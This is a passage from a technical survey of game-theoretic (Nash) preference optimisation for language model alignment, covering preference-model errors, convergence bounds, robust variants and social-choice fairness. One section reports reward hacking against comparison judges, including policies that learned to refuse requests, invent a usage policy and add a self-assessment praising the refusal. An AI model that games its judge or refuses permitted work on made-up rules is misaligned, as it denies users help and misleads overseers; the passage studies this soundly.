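| 0.55 | 36.4% | 9.1% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 0.51 | 39.2% | 2.0% | 58.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.49 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60.0% |

The estimates in the last two rows differ by two percentage points, but only one produces a cycle. At 0.49, A beats both other responses under the model, so the computed equilibrium is to always answer A.

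The size of the model's errors limits the damage they can do. If every entry of the model is within ε of the truth, the model's win rate between any two policies is also within ε of the true one, because a win rate is an average of entries. The computed equilibrium wins at least half the time against any rival under the model, so its true win rate is at least 1/2 − ε and its exploitability is at most 2ε. In the last row, the error is 0.11, which guarantees a win rate of at least 39%, and "always A" comes close to this limit by winning 40% against C.

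A KL penalty makes the policy itself less sensitive to these errors. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, lowering the estimate from 0.51 to 0.49 raises A's share only from about 56% to 59%. Horwitz and colleagues prove a general bound. For the ordinary regularised game, the KL divergence between the equilibria of two preference models is at most (ε/τ)², where ε is now the largest difference between their entries. For ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.04 at τ = 0.1 but 4 at τ = 0.01, which allows almost any change.

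In both bounds, ε is the largest error, but a test set measures the average error. Suppose a fourth response, D, loses to each of the others 90% of the time, but the model predicts that it beats each of them 55% of the time. The computed equilibrium always answers D, so it loses 90% of comparisons with A, B or C. The model can still have high measured accuracy if D never appears in the test data.

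### Building a preference model

The most direct design is the language model described earlier, which reads the prompt and both answers together. Munos and colleagues assume that its preferences are antisymmetric, but a network that reads one answer before the other may treat them differently because of their order.

Let Q(y, y′) be the probability that the model picks y when y comes first. Suppose Q(A, B) = 0.9 and Q(B, A) = 0.3, so A wins 90% of the time in first place and 70% in second. The usual repair averages the two orders:

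P(A ≻ B) = [Q(A, B) + 1 − Q(B, A)] / 2 = 0.8.

The same formula gives B 0.2, so the two probabilities add up to one. It also makes any response tie with itself. Without the repair, a policy listed first might beat an identical copy 60% of the time, and the argument for self-play would no longer hold.

Choosing the order at random, instead of querying both orders and averaging, halves the number of queries and gives the same result on average, with more noise. Neither method recovers preferences that the judge's position bias has masked. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging turns every comparison into a tie, which gives the policy no training signal.

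Another design guarantees antisymmetry. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that they credit partly to a 2025 paper by Zhang and others (not the team behind INPO). It turns each response into a vector φ and sets

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′)).

Θ is a skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping the two responses flips the sign of the result. In the simplest case, each response gets two numbers, and the comparison of (u₁, u₂) with (v₁, v₂) depends on u₁v₂ − u₂v₁. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 1.39) for B and (−0.61, −0.41) for C reproduce the whole A-B-C cycle. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

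The network processes each response only once, and comparing all the pairs afterwards takes simple arithmetic. But because it never processes two responses together, it may miss a contradiction between them that would reveal a mistake.

### Can a policy exploit a judge that compares answers?

Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", but they don't test this. One argument for it is that win rates have an upper limit, so a flaw in the preference model can't produce an enormous reward. But in the example with D, a false win rate of 55% is enough to make the policy choose D every time. Self-play doesn't correct this, because once every answer is D, the answers tie with each other, and the model predicts that any policy that switches to A will lose.

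*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a direct test on problems with correct solutions. A judge compared two solutions from the same policy, and the one it preferred received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of judgements, where the judge saw one solution at a time. The researchers had hoped that an incorrect solution would be less likely to fool the judge when shown beside a correct one. Comparisons trained the policy more efficiently to please the judge, but they didn't help the judge recognise correct solutions.

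A likely reason is that a comparison must have a winner even when both solutions are correct or both are wrong. Something other than correctness, such as style or confidence, then decides the reward. A judge that grades solutions separately can give both the same mark. However, the experiment was preliminary, and the researchers didn't examine the resulting solutions in detail.

The experiment with reasoning judges by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, shows what such exploitation can look like. Policies trained on single scores from reasoning judges learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and then add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The judge's prompt already contained a rule against manipulative answers, because earlier runs had produced them. Policies trained on win rates also misled the judges. By default, these runs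 lacked a KL penalty, the main restraint that Nash-MD places on a policy, because the researchers found that adding one didn't improve performance.

The evidence in favour of comparisons comes mostly from images and video. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained a generator of unusual driving scenes with two kinds of reward model, one that compared two samples and one that scored each sample separately. The comparison model predicted preferences more accurately on test data. Training with it for 200 steps on five scenarios also produced more realistic vehicles, while training on separate scores sometimes produced artefacts typical of reward hacking. But the researchers compared the videos by eye, and the reward model's greater accuracy could be enough to explain the improvement. The image experiment in *Pref-GRPO* avoids this second problem because the win rates and the raw scores came from the same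 model.

Comparisons therefore seem to help when the problem is an inflated score, but not when the judge prefers the wrong answer. The second problem is harder to fix for language models, and the game has no way to detect it.

### How much data does training need?

More comparisons can reduce errors if they involve the right responses. A fixed dataset for estimating a reward mainly has to cover the responses that a good policy would give. For a game, the dataset must also compare the policy's responses with those of every possible rival, because otherwise we can't be sure that a rival wouldn't beat it. Ye and colleagues (2024) handle gaps in a fixed dataset with conservative estimates, which steer the policy away from responses that may have weaknesses the data don't reveal.

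Ye and colleagues also study online learning, where the developer can collect new comparisons in each round. Theorists measure success by regret, the sum of the policies' duality gaps over T rounds. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the regret of Ye and colleagues' method grows as √T, so the average gap shrinks as 1/√T. But the method has to fit an explicit preference model and solve a complete minimax problem in every round.

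Lee and colleagues prove a faster rate for the bilinear model. If the policy is the regularised equilibrium of an estimated Θ, its gap is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, so halving the error divides the bound by four. Without a penalty, the bound is proportional to the error itself, as in the argument with ε. The penalty rounds off the peak of the payoff, so a small displacement from the peak lowers the payoff very little. This holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, although the constant grows roughly in proportion to 1/τ.

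A method that always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate then has regret that grows only as (log T)². The bound also contains a factor of d⁴, where d is the length of the vectors. For d = 4,096, a common size inside language models, that factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴. The proof also assumes that the available responses cover the feature space well enough. Nan and colleagues point out that under a KL penalty the result still has a factor exponential in 1/τ.

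Nan and colleagues prove that this kind of factor can be real for INPO. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in a run stays a constant distance from equilibrium as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of samples per round. For τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this covers runs of up to about 1.8 billion samples.

INPO compares only responses sampled from its current policy. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent response with probability e^(−25), or about once in 72 billion attempts, and this response beats each of the others 90% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the regularised equilibrium uses it almost always, but INPO can't learn that the response is good until the current policy produces it.

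Their solution, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a second policy, the explorer. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimate each response's win rate against the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to these win rates with a squared-error loss like INPO's. An extra term rewards it for keeping its own recent responses likely, which stops it from moving too far.
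3. Choose a new explorer that writes responses on which the data so far constrain the policy least.

ENPO has regret that grows as √T without the exponential factor, and needs neither a separate preference model nor a minimax solver. However, it needs many comparisons because each round re-estimates the win rates of all the responses collected so far, and the hundredth round alone takes about a million comparisons.

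DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that needs less compute. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and repeated each configuration three times. XPO in the table is an exploratory version of DPO that assumes Bradley–Terry scores. GPT-4o-mini judged both benchmarks, and the ranges are standard deviations across runs.

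| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% ± 1.5 | 45.3% ± 2.6 |
| INPO, smallest step size | 53.7% ± 0.4 | 50.8% ± 1.9 |
| INPO, step size eight times larger | 30.2% ± 2.4 | 17.7% ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, smallest step size | 52.0% ± 1.3 | 50.7% ± 2.1 |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 58.3% ± 1.0 | 55.1% ± 2.2 |

DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the smallest step size. It leads because it tolerates larger steps, which ruin INPO. The term that holds the policy back could explain this tolerance even if exploration contributes nothing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the lead of the best DENPO setting over the best INPO setting shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.1. The annotator was a reward model, so its preferences contained no cycles.

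At the smallest step size, INPO gained 19 points on AlpacaEval with a penalty of τ = 0.0025, even though the worst-case theorem covers only runs of more than 10⁴¹ samples at that penalty. Either networks generalise to good responses they have never sampled, or the benchmark doesn't detect what they miss.

### Planning for a wrong preference model

Another approach is to assume the preference model contains errors and optimise for the worst case. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference table. The KL divergence between this table and the estimated one, summed over all pairs, can be at most ρ.

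In the A-B-C game, erasing C's 60–40 lead over A uses 0.02 of the adversary's budget, while erasing A's 80–20 lead over B uses 0.22. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can therefore erase only C's lead. The robust policy avoids relying on leads that the adversary can reverse with little of its budget. If the true preferences lie within the budget, the policy's payoff is at least the worst-case value.

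Finding the worst rival and the worst preference table together belongs to a class of problems that is intractable in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its rival, the preference table and a multiplier that penalises the adversary for exceeding its budget. The average policy converges, but unless a further assumption holds, the guarantee allows for an error of at least ρ/(4τ). With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, both of which appear in their experiments, this minimum is 1, the entire range of a win rate. The bound on the number of updates can also grow as e^(1/τ). Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

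Their first experiment used 60 small cyclic games, each with one lead of 1.5 to 4 percentage points and two of 25 to 40. When the training and test budgets matched, the robust policy's worst case was better than the ordinary equilibrium's in every game, by 0.016 to 0.049. But a policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary equilibrium when the test budget was 0.1 or less, meaning the preference model was nearly right.

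A second experiment simulated three groups of annotators, who preferred detailed, concise or balanced text, and varied the size of each group. The robust policy beat Nash-MD under at least 77% of the resulting preference tables in every setting, and the smallest training budget worked best. Narrow and large wins count equally in this percentage, so it doesn't measure how much the policy gained.

For text summarisation, Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on PairRM's judgements, then used three unrelated language models to compare its summaries with those of Nash-MD. The robust version won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49% in the other. This is encouraging because the three judges were not used in training. But the robust version also replaced Nash-MD's mixture opponent with a separately trained rival, which may have helped even without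 the adversarial preferences. Only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle in PairRM's judgements.

### Avoiding the worst outcomes

Horwitz and colleagues change the game for a different reason, to account for risk. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against everything the opponent writes, while another always beats 60% of the opponent's responses and always loses to the rest. Their average win rates are the same, so they score equally in the ordinary game. The risk-sensitive game can replace that average with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst cases. Over the worst quarter, the first response still scores 60% and the second scores zero. A smoother alternative, entropic risk, uses all the outcomes but gives bad ones more weight.

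The risk adjustment protects a policy from opponents' responses that it handles badly, but it assumes the preference model is correct. It still allows self-play, even though the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs no longer add up to one. The payoffs differ only by a constant, which doesn't change which responses are best, so both players keep making the same updates.

The guarantees require a KL penalty at least twice as large as a measure of how much the risk adjustment distorts the game. Estimating risk from m samples also introduces a bias of about 1/m, which further training doesn't remove. Horwitz and colleagues correct most of this bias by tracking it during training, without extra samples. The preference data needed can still grow exponentially with the degree of entropic risk aversion.

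They tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. An answer won only if a language model preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. On the hardest 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time (±9.5), compared with 27.1% (±12.3) for online IPO, the strongest of the ordinary methods. Each test used 100 prompts, so the hardest 12.5% is only 12 or 13 prompts.

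Horwitz and colleagues tested five risk-sensitive policies on four types of prompt. In seven of the 20 comparisons, the win rate on the hardest quarter was lower than that of online IPO. Only the most successful policy improved on all four types, by five points on average, while the other four gained between 0.2 and 2.0. These results are less uniform than the paper's conclusion that risk-sensitive training consistently improves the worst cases.

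## Does the equilibrium represent people's preferences fairly?

When people disagree, training has to combine their preferences into one policy for everyone. The equilibrium does this with better guarantees than maximising a reward score. But comparisons provide little information about how much people care, and the equilibrium can fully satisfy a majority while giving no weight to the preferences of a large minority.

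### Three groups and three answers

Munos and colleagues argue for the equilibrium with an example of three groups, each of which has an opinion about only one pair of responses. Group 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. On every other pair, each group picks either response half the time. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and groups 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. The equilibrium is then

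y₁: 1/3 + ε/2, y₂: 1/3 + ε/2, y₃: 1/3 − ε.

The table shows the results for ε = 1/30 and ε = −1/30.

| | Groups of 30%, 35%, 35% | Groups of 36.7%, 31.7%, 31.7% |
|---|---|---|
| y₂ beats y₁ | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| y₁ beats y₃ | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| y₃ beats y₂ | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Policy with the highest reward | Always y₁ | Always y₂ |
| Equilibrium (y₁, y₂, y₃) | 35%, 35%, 30% | 31.7%, 31.7%, 36.7% |

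In the first column, y₁ wins half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.675 = 0.5). The same calculation gives one half for y₂ and y₃, so no response beats the equilibrium policy.

The reward-based policy switches from y₁ to y₂ because their scores are almost equal. In the first column, y₁ wins 50.8% of comparisons on average and y₂ wins 49.2%, and in the second column these figures swap. The equilibrium changes by only a few percentage points. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is less sensitive to group sizes and reflects the diversity of people's preferences more closely.

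The first conclusion depends partly on leaving out the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF in the first column produces y₁ about 45% of the time, y₂ 23% and y₃ 32%, and its probabilities change smoothly with ε too. The equilibrium can also change abruptly, as it did in the A-B-C game when a small error broke the cycle.

The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. If group 1 shrinks to 2% and the others grow to 49% each, the equilibrium becomes 49% y₁, 49% y₂ and 2% y₃. The policy then answers y₂ almost half the time, although only group 1 favours it and all of group 3 prefers y₃ to it. Always answering y₁ would lose at most 51% of comparisons against any rival. The equilibrium removes that small weakness by often giving a response that few people favour.

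### The equilibrium as a lottery

The equilibrium of the game without penalties is the maximal lottery that Fishburn studied in 1984. To define it, let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p over responses is maximal if

Σ p(a) M(a, b) q(b) ≥ 0 for every other lottery q,

where the sum runs over all pairs a and b. Dividing M by the number of people gives 2P(a ≻ b) − 1, so the condition means that p wins at least half the time against every q.

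*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for populations in which some people are indifferent between two responses, provided each indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side. Developers don't need to know who is indifferent, as long as indifferent people choose at random.

Voting theorists judge a voting rule by the properties it guarantees. The maximal lottery has all the properties in the table, apart from complications when responses tie exactly. The last column shows which of these properties the regularised equilibrium keeps.

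| Property | Meaning | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | If a majority prefers one response to each alternative, that response gets all the probability | Lost |
| Smith consistency | Only responses in the top set, defined below, get any probability | Lost |
| Independence of losing responses | Adding a response that loses to the lottery changes nothing | Lost |
| Clone consistency | Exact copies of a response share its probability, and the rest stays the same | Kept if the copies also share its reference probability |
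| Reinforcement | If two populations have the same lottery, so does the combined population | Kept |

The first three fail because the regularised equilibrium gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce. In the earlier example of five labellers, the maximal lottery always selects y₃. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium selects y₃ 64% of the time, y₁ 31% and y₂ 5%.

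Clones matter here because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. If someone adds two exact copies of C to the A-B-C game, the maximal lottery still gives A 1/3, B 1/6 and all versions of C together 1/2. In a Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs, the top response changes from A to B, as it did earlier when C made up 60% of the compared responses. With a KL penalty, copies can also change the equilibrium if they add reference probability. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, adding one copy of A raises the combined probability of A and its copy to 53%, from 44% for A alone.

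*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that adding a near-copy of an option can change even the maximal lottery, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose A beats every other option. If we add a near-copy that beats A 50.1% of the time and beats the other options as often as A does, all the probability moves from A to the near-copy. This does little harm if users can hardly tell the two apart.

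Reinforcement, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit to Brandl and colleagues (2016), follows from the definition. If no rival beats the lottery in either population, none can beat it in the combined population, because the win rate there is a weighted average of the win rates in the two. The argument also works with a KL penalty, because the KL terms don't depend on the population.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested some of these properties on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. They prompted it to name a favourite colour out of red, green and blue, and each training set contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. The first test used the five-labeller example, with red, green and blue as y₁, y₂ and y₃. The model trained using PPO with a reward model almost always answered red, while the model trained with SPO almost always answered blue, the majority's first choice. Without green, both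 models answered blue, so the reward-based result depended on an option that neither model chose.

In another test, three equal groups had cyclic preferences over colours. SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while PPO settled on green, although the preferences favoured no colour overall. The test is valuable because few experiments on language models include a real cycle. But a choice between three words is close to the tabular setting of the theory, so the result doesn't show that training finds the right lottery over long answers.

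### When does the lottery use more than one response?

Liu and colleagues prove in their work on Condorcet cycles that, when there are no exact ties, the equilibrium is a single response if and only if that response beats every other. In one of their examples, y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, but y₄ beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always outputs y₄.

When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium uses at least three. They all come from the top set, or Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group. Suppose a policy sometimes answers from outside this set. A rival that answers only from the set, with the same relative probabilities as the policy, would tie with the policy's answers inside the set and beat those outside, so the policy can't be an equilibrium. If the policy never answers from the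 top set, any response in the set beats it.

The equilibrium may still leave out some members of the top set. Liu and colleagues give a cycle of four responses in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. With their preferences for the remaining pairs, the only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probability 1/3 each and y₄ probability zero. y₄ beats y₁ two-thirds of the time, but wins only 44% of the time against the equilibrium mixture.

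Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They show that a response that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of responses grows, and without one the equilibrium has to mix. This holds even if some labellers have arbitrary rankings, provided that more than half follow the Luce model. But like their theorem on cycles, the result applies to small panels of labellers, not to the population they come from.

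Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much these properties depend on using the win probability itself as the payoff. They replace P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ. If there are no ties and Ψ is continuous at one half, the game is Smith consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

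The first condition keeps the game symmetric, and the second makes losing a comparison worse than tying. Condorcet consistency requires only that payoffs be at least Ψ(1/2) for win probabilities above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) for those below 1/2.

Ψ can also represent a flawed preference model. These properties then still hold if the model's distortion of the probabilities is antisymmetric and preserves every majority. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee antisymmetry.

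But Smith consistency only loosely constrains how often the policy should give each answer. In the A-B-C game, three Smith-consistent payoffs lead to different mixes. The usual payoff gives 33% A, 17% B and 50% C. The log-odds of winning gives 32%, 15% and 53%. A payoff that counts only the direction of each majority gives one third each.

### A majority can take everything

If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and there are no other responses, the equilibrium policy always produces y₁, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. Maximising a reward score has the same result, so this isn't a reason to prefer RLHF, but it does conflict with the idea that the equilibrium preserves diversity.

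A KL penalty makes the equilibrium less one-sided. With a reference policy that uses both responses equally, the regularised equilibrium gives y₁ 52.5% of the time when τ = 0.1 and 73% of the time when τ = 0.01. The penalty protects the minority only as far as the reference policy already did. If the reference policy gives y₂ 1% of the time, the penalty won't raise that figure. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a similar complaint about RLHF, where the penalty pulls the policy towards an unaligned pre-trained model.

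Another option is to aim for proportions directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 51–49 split in preferences becomes a 51–49 split in answers. Shi and colleagues prove that no game of a broad kind can guarantee this. Their theorem makes three demands on the payoffs:

- Every response has the same payoff against itself.
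- The payoff of one response against a different one is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities.
- That function is the same for every target policy and any number of responses.

A payoff cannot make the target policy the only equilibrium for every possible target if it is a smooth function of only the ratio between two responses' target probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win probability depends only on this ratio, so no smooth function Ψ of the win probability achieves preference matching either. A payoff that depends on the number of possible responses would work, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

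The theorem covers only games without penalties. With the log-odds payoff and Bradley–Terry preferences, a response's payoff is its score minus the opponent's average score. Adding a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy then gives exactly the preference-matching policy. RLHF with the same penalty gives the same policy, so in this case the game adds nothing. Shi and colleagues cite a method by Xiao and colleagues (2024) that achieves preference matching by slightly changing the RLHF objective.

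Proportional answers make sense for questions about taste or opinion. But if 20% of people hold a false belief about a medicine, a policy that repeats it to 20% of users isn't fair in any useful sense.

### How much people care

Suppose people ask about a medicine, and answer X leaves out a warning that answer Y includes. The warning doesn't apply to 51% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, X is worth 0.6 to this group and Y 0.5, because X is shorter. The other 49% could be badly harmed without the warning, so X is worth 0 to them and Y 0.9. On average, X is worth about 0.31 and Y about 0.70. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, X wins 51% of comparisons, and the equilibrium always answers X.

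A reward model trained on the same comparisons would also rank X first. A comparison records only the winner, so if people choose consistently, neither method can distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

However, if people choose less consistently when they care less, win rates partly reflect how strongly they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))), where u is that person's own value and κ measures how reliably values determine choices. With κ = 5, the 51% pick X only 62% of the time, while the 49% pick Y 99% of the time. X then wins just 32% of all comparisons, so the equilibrium is to answer Y. X wins most comparisons only if κ is above about 39.

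Gölz and colleagues measure how much value a method can lose in the worst case. They call this its distortion, the highest average value that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average value of the policy that the method produces. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the equilibrium is at most

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

For κ = 5 this is 2.53, so the equilibrium achieves at least 39% of the best possible average.

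The proof relies on the fact that the logistic curve isn't far from a straight line when values lie between 0 and 1. Write U(π) for the average value of a policy. Gölz and colleagues bound the curve with straight lines, which gives

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ κ [U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π′)], where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

The equilibrium wins at least half the time against any allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average value. For that rival, the left-hand side is therefore at least zero, and the rival's average value is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the equilibrium's, which is the bound above.

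If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a better bound when there are many responses. To see why, suppose that about 20% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With κ = 5, the minority's strong preference for a exactly balances the majority's weak preference against it, and every pair of responses ties. The average value of a is about 0.20 and that of each alternative is 0.08, but no method can distinguish a from the rest using these comparisons. If each person gives several comparisons, the same bound holds for any method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to all the others.

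Reward-based training can do much worse than the equilibrium. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least roughly κ when κ is large, which is twice the equilibrium's distortion. It is at most the square of the bound above. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially in κ. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three responses and two groups, and the following numbers fit it for κ = 5.

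| | Value to 2.5% of people | Value to 97.5% of people | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.975 |

Suppose c makes up 99.6% of the responses in the training comparisons, but the reference policy almost never writes it. Response b beats c 3.1% of the time and a beats it 3.0% of the time, so the reward model scores b slightly higher than a. The KL constraint keeps the policy from using c much, and maximising the score shifts almost all of the policy's probability to b. The equilibrium also takes into account the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 71% of the time.

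This requires the answers compared in the training data to be very different from the reference policy's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, which is closer to what happens when developers collect fresh samples.

The guarantee for the equilibrium also holds in the KL-regularised game, but only relative to policies no further from the reference than the equilibrium policy itself. The equilibrium policy achieves at least the same fraction of the best average value among those policies. A strong penalty can therefore still lead to a low average if no policy near the reference is good.

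A policy can also have a high average value while a minority gets nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for separate groups. For large κ the bound is about κ/2, so it offers little protection when people choose almost without error.

### A lottery that nobody would choose

A mixed policy can also do badly for everyone. Suppose that three equal groups rank four responses as follows.

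| | First (worth 1) | Second (worth 0.9) | Third (worth 0.8) | Last (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | D | B |

If people always pick the answer they value more, A, B and C form a cycle, and D loses to each of them two-thirds of the time. The equilibrium picks A, B and C a third of the time each and never picks D. Every person has a one-in-three chance of getting the answer they rank last, and an expected value of 0.63. D would give everyone 0.8 for certain, so all three groups would prefer D to the lottery.

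Reward-based training doesn't produce D either, because D also has the lowest average win rate. It would produce A, B or C, more or less by chance, and one group would always get its worst answer. The lottery at least spreads the bad outcomes over the groups when similar prompts come up many times. If everyone ranked D second instead of third, D would beat each of the others and the equilibrium would always produce it.

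Noise in people's choices can make D the equilibrium here too. With κ = 5, people often can't tell an answer worth 0.8 from one worth 0.9, but they almost never pick one worth 0. D then wins 54% of comparisons with each of the others, so it becomes the equilibrium. At κ = 10 it wins only 46%, and the equilibrium is the lottery again. An annotator model that strongly favours one of two nearly equal answers behaves like people with a large κ, even if the people it is supposed to represent would hesitate.
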